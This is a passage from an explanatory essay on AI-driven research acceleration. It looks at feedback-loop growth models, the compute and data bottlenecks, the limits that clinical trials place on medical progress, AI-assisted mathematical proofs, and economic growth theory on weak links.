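After one year the three curves are hard to tell apart, although one of them is three years from infinity.

The economist Charles Jones introduced a now-standard model of research in 1995, dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β), where L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers may duplicate each other's work, in which case doubling their number less than doubles the rate of progress. The exponent β is above zero because ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, r is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth slows down.

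The result changes if AI systems do the research. Let A measure their efficiency, so that a fixed amount of computing power, C, can run a number of AI researchers proportional to A. Then L = CA, and the equation becomes dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β). Now r is 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 when λ is larger than β. For example, if λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, progress slows with a fixed human staff (r = 0.5) but accelerates with AI researchers whose numbers grow with A (r = 1.25), even though ideas get harder to find at the same rate in both cases.

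Thorstad's critics are therefore right that diminishing returns do not rule out an explosion, but they still have to show that λ is larger than β and stays larger as A grows by many factors of ten. Using constant exponents, as the equation does, assumes that λ stays larger. Ord adds that A stands for efficiency here, so the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not necessarily in its intelligence.

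### How long each round takes

In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a simpler way for computer speed to become infinite. Suppose AIs take over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. Because the AIs run on those computers, they now work twice as fast and complete the next doubling in one year, and the one after that in six months. The series 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on adds up to 4, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

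Ord shows that this result depends on the time per round shrinking toward zero. He calls this time the generation time, a term from the study of populations and epidemics. In Solomonoff's model, it halves with every round. A real round of AI development includes designing chips, training models or running tests, and some of that work will always take time.

Suppose computer speed can never double in less than one month. The first five doublings then take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one takes a month. After 46.5 months the computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. At four years, when speed becomes infinite in Solomonoff's calculation, they are 64 times as fast. Monthly doubling then makes them about 4,000 times faster each year. This growth is extraordinarily fast, but it is exponential, so no date on the curve is special.

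Growth can be even faster without reaching infinity. If A starts at 2 and every monthly round squares it, A goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and passes four billion after five months. Growth like this eventually overtakes every exponential. But A is still finite on any given date, because only a finite number of rounds have taken place and each has added a finite amount.

Ord proves that a singularity in this kind of model requires generation times to shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, and A to grow without limit. If generations all take the same time, or last 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year and so on, their total has no limit, and there is no singularity no matter how large the gains are. If they last 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year and so on, infinitely many fit into one year, and there is a singularity even if each generation adds only the same small amount to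 A.

AI research contains many feedback loops of different lengths. An agent can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but if the model never changes, those gains probably run out quickly. Improving the way developers train models takes months. Replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Ord thinks AI could shorten each loop considerably, but not to zero.

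He therefore expects any explosion to go through several phases. Progress is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and the growth rate climbs. Once the generation time can fall no further, growth is exponential again but much faster, and it finally levels off as AI approaches some limit. That limit could be the best possible intelligence, or it could be much lower because of the training data, the type of chip or the design of the first system.

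Self-improvement could still be fast and dangerous. Ord points out that if AI only made research ten times faster and changed nothing else about the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

Ord also uses mathematics to extend Thorstad's point about local evidence. Suppose a measure of AI's ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Growth rates that rise steadily give A = e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Whether a curve has a singularity depends on its whole course, so no finite stretch of data can show whether there will be one. Sceptics can't rule one out from a slow period either, because a fast one could follow. Ord still treats a measured r above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against it. He also suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report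 their generation times.

### Researchers without enough chips

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no more chips for experiments, most of them might be unable to run any. Optimists answer that better researchers waste fewer experiments, because they can choose more promising ideas, test them on small models and predict the results on large ones.

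Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose research effort depends equally on computing power and labour, and a laboratory starts with one unit of each. If σ is 0.5, infinitely many researchers would only double its research effort, because the fixed amount of computing power would limit it. If σ is 2, a million times as many researchers would multiply research effort by about 250,000.

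Whitfill and Wu apply this to an explosion in which the software improves but the chips stay fixed. If σ is above 1, λ still has to be larger than β. If σ is below 1, additional AI labour eventually stops helping, and an explosion would require ideas to get *easier* to find as AI improves. If ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could have set off an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

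They then tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If computing power and labour can easily replace each other, companies should respond by buying far more computing power per employee. The four companies did, which gave an estimate of 2.58 for σ. On that estimate, a shortage of computing power would not prevent an explosion.

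The answer reversed when Whitfill and Wu counted experiments instead of raw computing power. The most useful experiments may have to be nearly as large as the company's best models, and those models have grown so fast that each such experiment has become more expensive even though computing power has become cheaper. Their estimate of σ was then −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

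The data aren't good enough to show which of the two estimates is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. No company published its research computing power for the whole period, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is a particular problem for the second estimate because it fixes the number of large experiments a company can run, one of the two things being compared.

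Other evidence gives some support to the pessimistic version. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the measured progress in language-model algorithms came from changes whose advantage grows with scale. A researcher limited to small experiments would have underestimated or missed them. That makes large experiments valuable, but better researchers might still manage with fewer of them.

### Efficiency and capability

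The equations so far treat AI labour as a single quantity, so enough copies of a weak researcher are as good as a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this assumption implausible for AI research. The assumption implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

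Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. In his model, if human staff and computing power stay fixed, an explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and rapid progress in one cannot make up for slow progress in the other.

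If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster and faster, but the tasks that people still have to do limit the whole process. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of task, but the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour more thinly.

Tadepalli turns each requirement into a ratio that has to be above 1. For efficiency, he divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. Efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading laboratories about 2.4-fold. He uses continuous growth rates, so the ratio is 0.92 divided by 0.86, or 1.07. Each doubling of total research effort has therefore slightly more than doubled efficiency, barely enough to keep the process going. The plausible range is 0.45 to 2.52. Earlier estimates of similar ratios are just as inconclusive, with central values from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89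 for language models.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks with a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons. He assumes that a model can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, and he uses METR's tasks to estimate how research work is divided between short and long ones. On these assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do. After allowing for growth that came from larger computers, he gets a ratio of 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

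He then ran the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges. Both ratios were above 1 in 49% of the runs. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect only the spread of published estimates. Efficiency was the lower ratio in 80% of the runs. It was also the largest source of uncertainty. None of the runs with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

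The capability ratio is probably too high. METR's tasks are tidier than most research, and AI does much worse on work that needs judgement. Ord points out that even an infinite time horizon would mean only that a system never failed at the kind of task in METR's test. It could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. If the tasks left for people differ in kind from the ones AI has mastered, a longer time horizon won't enable AI to automate 60% of them.

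Tadepalli's model also counts only the computing power that runs the AI researchers. It leaves out what is needed for experiments and for training new models, so the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied would be a further obstacle. In his equations, A becomes infinite whenever both ratios stay above 1, but the equations are continuous and have no generation time. With a minimum generation time, the same conditions could still produce a dramatic acceleration, but not a singularity.

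### What the laboratories have measured

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much AI research AI already does. Its researchers divided the company's work on new models into 378 categories, weighted them by the staff time each takes, and rated how far AI had automated each. By this measure, Claude, the company's AI model, "led" less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. "Led" means that Claude carries out the work while people supervise it, a level Anthropic labels AL4. The company used its own models to make the ratings and, as Tadepalli notes, published only the totals, so outsiders can't check how it rated particular tasks.

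Research speeds up less than a rise from 1% to 26% in six months might suggest. Suppose Claude did that 26% instantly and without supervision. If every kind of task were needed in fixed proportions, people would still have to do the other 74%, and research would go at most 1.35 times as fast. Under Tadepalli's central assumption, that more of one task can partly make up for less of another, the limit is about 2.2 times. With fixed proportions, AI would have to do 90% of the work to make research ten times as fast. These figures are only a rough guide, because AI also helps with tasks it doesn't lead.

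They fit Anthropic's results. The company reports no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. The 1.9-fold speedup that METR found in the company's benchmark scores is good evidence that AI speeds up AI development, but not that an explosion is under way. An explosion would require the speedup itself to keep growing, and a single increase in speed, even a large one, only makes the curve steeper.

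That may not happen, because the work left to people could be harder to automate. Ord notes that much of AI's recent progress has relied on training with rewards that a program can verify, and that performance may level off where no such rewards exist. Claude's share of the research could then rise quickly at first and stall once most of the remaining tasks can be judged only by an expert.

Economists have begun looking for ways to measure the whole loop. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare AI research to picking apples, where AI can reach only up to a certain height. AI may pick the lower apples very quickly, but after that, progress depends on how fast its reach improves. In another 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues propose measuring the strength of the loop more directly, by estimating how much progress responds overall to changes in AI's efficiency and capability. Tadepalli says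 his method needs more assumptions than theirs but can make better use of historical data. The method Cunningham and colleagues propose depends on information that AI companies mostly keep private.

Some of the people with access to that information expect rapid change. In September 2026 more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, published a paper on the accelerating pace of AI. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that take months.

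METR's figures give a similar result if the recent trend continues. If the time horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 doubled every four months, it would reach about 1,700 hours, or ten months of full-time work, by the middle of 2028. If it doubled every seven months, as it did on average from 2019 to early 2025, it would reach only about 230 hours, or six weeks. Either way, the AI would fail at tasks of that length half the time, and most of the tasks would have a clear goal that somebody else had chosen.

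## From machine intelligence to scientific and medical results

AI research is unusually easy to speed up because almost all of it happens on computers. But a biologist has to wait for cells to grow, and a doctor has to wait for patients to recover or relapse. The fourth link in the golden-age claim is that more intelligent machines would make discoveries multiply. Whether they would depends largely on how much of science consists of thinking.

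### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, who also criticised Kurzweil's milestone charts, believes thinking is only part of science, and perhaps a small part. His 2008 essay *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, uses the word "thinkism" for the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. He imagines that people recognise the first machine more intelligent than themselves on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and says "not much" happens the next day.

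Kelly argues that nobody could discover how cells age by reading the literature and thinking about it, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Physicists a thousand times more intelligent than today's would still need a particle collider. A computer can simulate a cell faster than real time, but scientists have to test the simulation against real cells, which don't speed up.

He was replying to a scenario in which an AI solves protein folding in a few hours, orders proteins from laboratories by email and has a working nanomachine two days later. Part of this has since come true. By 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods, but no nanomachines followed. AlphaFold could do in minutes what had often taken months in a laboratory, but it couldn't have done so without training on the roughly 170,000 protein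 structures that experimenters had determined over half a century.

Kelly's argument is strong against an instant singularity but weaker against a fast one. He accepts that a superhuman AI would speed up science, perhaps significantly, and doesn't estimate by how much.

### What limits the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a former biology researcher, offered an estimate in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay that describes what could happen if everything goes right. He has an obvious stake in the subject, and says he had avoided writing about AI's benefits partly because it can look like propaganda when AI companies do it.

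Amodei starts from "powerful AI", which is more intelligent than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and can direct laboratory equipment. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed. He agrees with Kelly that they would still not transform the world in days. He writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", and Pinker had said much the same of processing power.

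He suggests that people think about intelligence as economists think about labour or land, by asking how much an extra unit helps when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei lists five things that could similarly limit the value of extra intelligence:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals and machinery take time to respond, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
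- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If errors double every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only ten days.
- **Human constraints.** These include laws, people's habits, and the duty not to harm anyone in an experiment.
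- **Physical laws.** For example, nothing travels faster than light.

Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen over time, and treats only the laws of physics as absolute. An AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what scientists now learn from live animals, or design a better particle accelerator. He also expects AI to keep improving itself, but thinks this will matter less than people imagine because each further gain in intelligence helps less than the last.

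### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei predicts that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He argues that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things, accounts for more than half of the field's progress. He thinks hundreds more remain and many don't depend on each other, so AI systems could work on them at the same time and make discoveries ten times as often. He is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century's progress in a single year, because some experiments have to follow others.

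As evidence that these discoveries depend on talent, he says that the same few people often make several of them, sometimes in small projects that nobody thought promising. He also says that many could have come much earlier. His main example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses. He says scientists had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

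The history of CRISPR supports him less than that. Researchers found the repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but nobody knew what they were for. In 2005 several groups noticed that the DNA between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses. They could see this only because other scientists had by then sequenced those viruses. An experiment in 2007 confirmed that CRISPR was a defence, and the editing tool followed in 2012. More intelligent researchers might have shortened the five years from 2007 to 2012 considerably, but for much of the time before that, the field lacked the necessary data.

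Some of the medical results Amodei predicts would take more than a century at the current rate of progress. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year and thinks AI could cut them by 95% or more. At 2% a year, a 95% cut would take almost 150 years. He also suggests that human lifespan could double to 150 years. Researchers couldn't confirm that within a decade by waiting to see how long people live, so they would need a reliable way to measure ageing over a short period, as Amodei acknowledges.

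### Three years of discovery, seven of trials

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, three for discovery and seven for human trials and approval. If AI made discovery instant, the drug would still take seven years, so the whole process would be only about 1.4 times as fast.

| Change | Discovery (years) | Trials and approval (years) | Total (years) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 7 | 10 | 1 |
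| Discovery ten times faster | 0.3 | 7 | 7.3 | 1.4 |
| Instant discovery | 0 | 7 | 7 | 1.4 |
| Instant discovery, trials twice as fast | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Instant discovery, trials in one year | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Real trials usually take longer than seven years. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade association, found in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021) that successful drugs took an average of 10.5 years from the start of the first human trial to approval.

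The 1.4 measures how much sooner one drug arrives, not how many drugs arrive each year. If AI produced ten times as many good candidates and hospitals could test them all at once, approvals would eventually rise tenfold even if every trial took as long as before. But the rise would not start for seven years. The trials would also need funding and ten times as many patients, and there may not be enough patients with a rare disease.

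Amodei thinks a drug that works very well could get through clinical trials in about a year. He argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and proving a small benefit takes a huge study. He is right that smaller benefits require larger trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug's benefit at the usual standard of proof, each of a trial's two groups needs about 16/d² patients, where d is the benefit divided by the normal spread between patients. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs 400 patients in each group, while a strong one with d = 0.8 needs 25.

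Safety testing doesn't shrink in the same way. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a particular side effect, doctors can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than one person in a thousand. Even a drug with a strong effect takes a long time to test if the disease develops slowly. A trial of a drug that prevents Alzheimer's disease has to run long enough for untreated people to develop it.

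Amodei's example of a fast approval is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which he says took nine months. In the United States, this was an emergency authorisation, and full approval came in August 2021. Pfizer's trial enrolled about 44,000 people and reached its final analysis after 170 of them had fallen ill, which happened quickly because the virus was so widespread. Governments had also paid for much of the work in advance, and regulators reviewed data as they arrived. Some of these changes could speed up other trials, but cases would accumulate more slowly for most diseases.

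Researchers can save more time by measuring an early sign of benefit, such as a smaller tumour, instead of waiting to see who lives longer. But the sign may mislead them. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, assuming that this would prevent deaths. When researchers later compared two of the drugs with a placebo, patients who took the drugs were more than twice as likely to die. Amodei hopes AI will help scientists develop better cell and animal models, or even simulations, that predict such outcomes. Scientists would still have to check those predictions against trials that measure the real outcome before anyone could safely rely on them.

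Raising the success rate of drug trials could matter more than speeding them up. According to the trade association's figures, 52% of drugs pass the first phase, which mainly tests safety. Only 29% of those pass the second, which gives the first real indication of whether the drug works. Then 58% pass the large third phase, and regulators approve 91% of the drugs that remain. Overall, 7.9% of drugs that enter trials are approved, or about one in 13. If AI doubled the success rate in the second phase, the same number of first-phase trials would produce twice as many new drugs, though more drugs would go through the costly third phase. If every candidate succeeded, the number of new drugs would rise almost thirteenfold, even if trials took as long as they do now.

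Better knowledge of disease raises the success rate of drugs. Minikel and colleagues found in *Refining the Impact of Genetic Evidence on Clinical Success* (2024) that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed when human genetics linked their target to the disease. AI can find more such links in existing data without waiting for biological processes in patients, so this may be its best route to a large gain in medicine.

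### Drugs and biology

Drugs found with AI have begun to produce results in patients. In *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* (2024), Jayatunga and colleagues tallied the results up to the end of 2023. Between 80% and 90% of the drugs had passed the first phase, well above the usual rate. Only about 40% of the ten drugs that had completed the second phase had passed it, and with so few drugs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. These results suggest that AI had become good at designing safe molecules but not clearly better at choosing what those molecules should do in the body.

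The best-known case is rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal lung-scarring disease. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the drug's target and the molecule itself. Xu and colleagues reported a trial of 71 patients in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The result is promising, but each group had only 17 or 18 people. Insilico took about 18 months to get from the target to a molecule ready for laboratory safety tests, and the trial results were published more than four years later.

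Other results are mixed. In December 2025 the drugmaker Takeda reported success in phase 3 trials of zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that chemists found using physics simulations and machine learning. Whether it counts as an AI drug depends on the definition. Earlier that year Recursion, a company that uses AI to search for treatments, dropped its leading drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit.

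One dispute in basic biology is over how much credit AI deserves for a discovery. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen replied that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude may have saved the group some time, but the discovery is little evidence of what AI can find without years of human laboratory work.

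Clark cited the design of viruses "from scratch" as one example of AI doing science. In 2025, for example, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used a known virus as a template for about 300 designs, 16 of which worked. The failure rate of about 95% didn't matter much because these viruses infect bacteria and a laboratory can test them within days, but the same rate would be disastrous in patients. AI's growing ability to run laboratory equipment, another of Clark's examples, would help most where experiments are short and people are the slowest part of the process.

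### Mathematics

Mathematics has produced the most impressive results of 2026, after a false claim about it embarrassed OpenAI the year before. In October 2025 one of the company's managers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found published solutions that the keeper of a list of open problems had missed. In May 2026 another OpenAI model disproved one of Erdős's conjectures, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August.

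OpenAI said each of those ten results cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) noted that it didn't say how many problems it had spent that much on without success. It was more open about the 722 manuscripts it published in October. They covered 372 groups of related results and came from about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. That suggests the model made publishable progress on roughly one problem in ten, using computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro for each result.

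About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Human readers must check the rest. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day later because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

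A Lean check shows that the code proves the statement written in it, but someone still has to confirm that the statement is the right one. The code can also differ from the paper it accompanies. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found such a mismatch in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but in a different way from the paper. Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who were working on the same problem, accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which it denied. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's claim about a third famous problem, in the theory behind particle physics, because the company has not released its 1,147-page proof.

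The strongest case is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are spread among the other numbers. On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, consisting of 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), specialists declared full confidence in it. They had confirmed that:

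1. experts had already vetted the Lean version of the hypothesis;
2. the whole library compiled without errors on dozens of people's computers;
3. the theorem it proved was exactly that version of the hypothesis;
4. several independently written programs accepted the proof.

The speed surprised mathematicians. Terence Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. But AI may not have brought the answer forward by decades, because Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a rival 900-page draft, written without AI, months earlier. Mathematicians are still checking that draft.

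Nobody, including Alpöge, yet fully understands the proof he and Claude found. He chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps in areas where he says he is not an expert, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis and wanted a proof mainly for the new ideas it might contain. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page draft guide for human readers that still takes thirteen steps for granted. The Clay Mathematics Institute won't consider paying its $1 million prize until at least two years after the proof is published, and only if mathematicians generally accept it, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

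### Why mathematics can move faster than medicine

Amodei's limits hardly apply to finding a proof, which requires no cells, patients or permits, and usually no new data. An AI can make thousands of attempts at once, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. Checking is also fast. Volunteers verified 17 million lines in about a day. Because a program can check whether a proof is correct, developers can also train models on mathematics by automatically rewarding correct proofs.

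Medicine has nothing like Lean. The only way to find out whether a drug helps people is to give it to many people and wait, and a failed attempt can take years and harm patients. Even a seemingly perfect explanation of why a drug should work wouldn't replace the trial, because it might leave out something about the body that nobody knows. Kelly's criticism of thinkism is therefore right about medicine but mostly wrong about mathematics. Other fields fall in between. Research on algorithms is close to mathematics, while chemistry and materials science depend on experiments that usually take less time than human trials.

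### Science as a whole

Any speedup of science as a whole would follow a long decline in how much each researcher achieves. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues defined research productivity as the growth that research produces divided by research effort. US research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but economic productivity was growing no faster, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of about 41. Keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

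These figures depend partly on the choice of scale. Bloom and colleagues treat each doubling of transistors as equal progress, although a recent doubling adds billions of them and an early one added a few thousand. Their figures for medicine avoid this problem because they are based on a count of new drugs. Research effort rose about ninefold between 1970 and 2015, and the number of new drugs per unit of effort fell by a factor of about five.

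Clark argues that AI can end this decline by doing part of the researchers' work. He points out that Anthropic's researchers now write almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. But ten times as much code need not lead to ten times as many discoveries. AI could also raise total research effort without making ideas easier to find. Bloom and colleagues calculate that the US has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep economic growth steady. At that rate, a single tenfold increase in effort would maintain today's growth for about 43 years, or support faster growth for a shorter period.

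AI is spreading through research. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution. *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) estimated that scientists who began writing with language models then posted 24% to 89% more papers, depending on field and background. But among those papers, sophisticated writing no longer indicated good research, so part of the increase may be weaker work that reads well.

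Hao and colleagues examined 41 million papers in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2026). Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. Some of that gap probably exists because ambitious, well-funded scientists adopt new tools first. AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 5% narrower, apparently because scientists used AI where data were already plentiful. If that continues, AI could speed up established fields while doing less to open new ones.

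The study that seemed to measure discovery most directly turned out to be unreliable. In a 2024 preprint, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, claimed that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials after getting an AI tool. MIT said in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data.

The measures that Bloom and colleagues used could show whether research productivity has stopped falling, which counts of papers can't, but some respond slowly. At the average pace of the 2010s, a drug that entered its first human trial in 2026 would not add to the number of approved drugs until about 2036.

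## From new technology to economic growth

New technology raises incomes only when people use it to produce more or better goods and services. The fifth link in the golden-age claim is that this would happen fast enough for the economy to surge. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year over the past century, which doubles it every 35 years. Kurzweil has been reluctant to say how much faster it would grow, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics revisited* notes. Others have given numbers, and the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas collected several in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026). Amodei has suggested growth of 10% to 15% a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has suggested 30% or more. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as 100% a year.

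Growth rates like these are hard to picture, so Moll and Imas suggest asking how much richer people will be in 15 years. An economy that grows by 4.7% a year doubles in that time. At 16.6% a year, it grows tenfold in 15 years and a hundredfold in 30. Moll and Imas think 4% to 5% is a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years and that more than 10% is extremely unlikely, but they say nothing in standard growth theory rules out a growth explosion.

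### The case for a surge

Growth has sped up enormously before. In a 2000 paper, Robin Hanson fitted a series of exponential curves to rough estimates of world output over two million years. In his account, output doubled about every 225,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years after they took up farming, and about every 15 years in the industrial era. The first change made growth 250 times as fast and the second 60 times, so another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

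Hanson himself said the pattern only weakly suggests that another jump is coming. It consists of two transitions, and the figures for the distant past are largely guesses about how many people were alive. Still, a long period of steady growth doesn't guarantee that growth will continue at the same rate. A forecaster in 1700 who extended the farming-era trend would have missed the Industrial Revolution.

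In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation for the acceleration. More people have more ideas, so he assumed that technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to population. For most of history, better technology also allowed more people to survive, without making them much richer. Together, these assumptions imply that the percentage growth rate of population is proportional to population itself, so dp/dt = kp², where p is population and k is a constant. This is hyperbolic growth, and it explains why a hyperbolic curve fitted world population so well until the 1960s.

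Kremer also used a natural experiment, in which rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut several populations off from each other. By 1500 the largest, in Europe, Asia and Africa, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island had died out. The model predicts this order, but five cases can't rule out other causes, such as differences in climate or in the animals people could domesticate.

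The feedback broke down when richer families began to have fewer children. Optimists think AI would restore it, because a richer economy can buy more computers to run more AI workers. In his IMF lecture, Clark said it had taken him almost 40 years to gain the experience he needed to give it. Asianet Newsable reported that he then asked what it would mean to run "hundreds or thousands of copies of me simultaneously".

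Copying workers could raise growth even without new ideas. An economy that buys more machines but has no more people to use them gains less from each new machine. If machines could do all the work, that limit would disappear, and output would rise in proportion to the stock of machines and other capital. The yearly growth rate would equal the share of output invested times the yearly output per dollar of capital, minus the share of capital that wears out each year.

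The US produces about 29 cents of output a year for each dollar of capital, and about 5% of its capital wears out annually. If a fully automated economy had the same ratio of output to capital and the same rate of wear, and invested a quarter of its output, it would grow by 0.25 × 0.29 − 0.05, or about 2% a year, no faster than today. If each dollar of capital produced a dollar of output a year, the economy would grow by 20% a year. Full automation therefore produces a surge in growth only if the machines are cheap compared with what they produce. Optimists expect them to be, since a chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars might one day do the work of a person who earns more than that every year.

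### Weak links

The main objection is that some necessary tasks, which economists call weak links, will not speed up. How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another and also matters for AI research.

Suppose output depends equally on two inputs, x and y, such as computing and physical work. A standard formula for output is [½x^ρ + ½y^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the inputs. Both inputs start at 1, so output is also 1. Then x rises to 100 while y stays at 1. If σ is 1, the formula becomes √(xy), and output rises tenfold. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and output rises to 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5), or about 1.98.

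| Elasticity of substitution | Output when x rises to 100 | Output when x rises without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | No limit |

With an elasticity of 0.5, a hundredfold improvement brings almost all the gain of an infinite one. Software, for example, accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so by the same formula, unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer.

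Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built a theory of AI and growth on this idea in 2019. They started from the economist William Baumol's observation that the sectors that improve fastest tend to shrink as a share of the economy, because their products become so cheap. Farming employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and fewer than 2% today. Automated tasks likewise soon become so cheap that they make up little of the economy, so automation has to keep spreading to new tasks just to keep growth steady.

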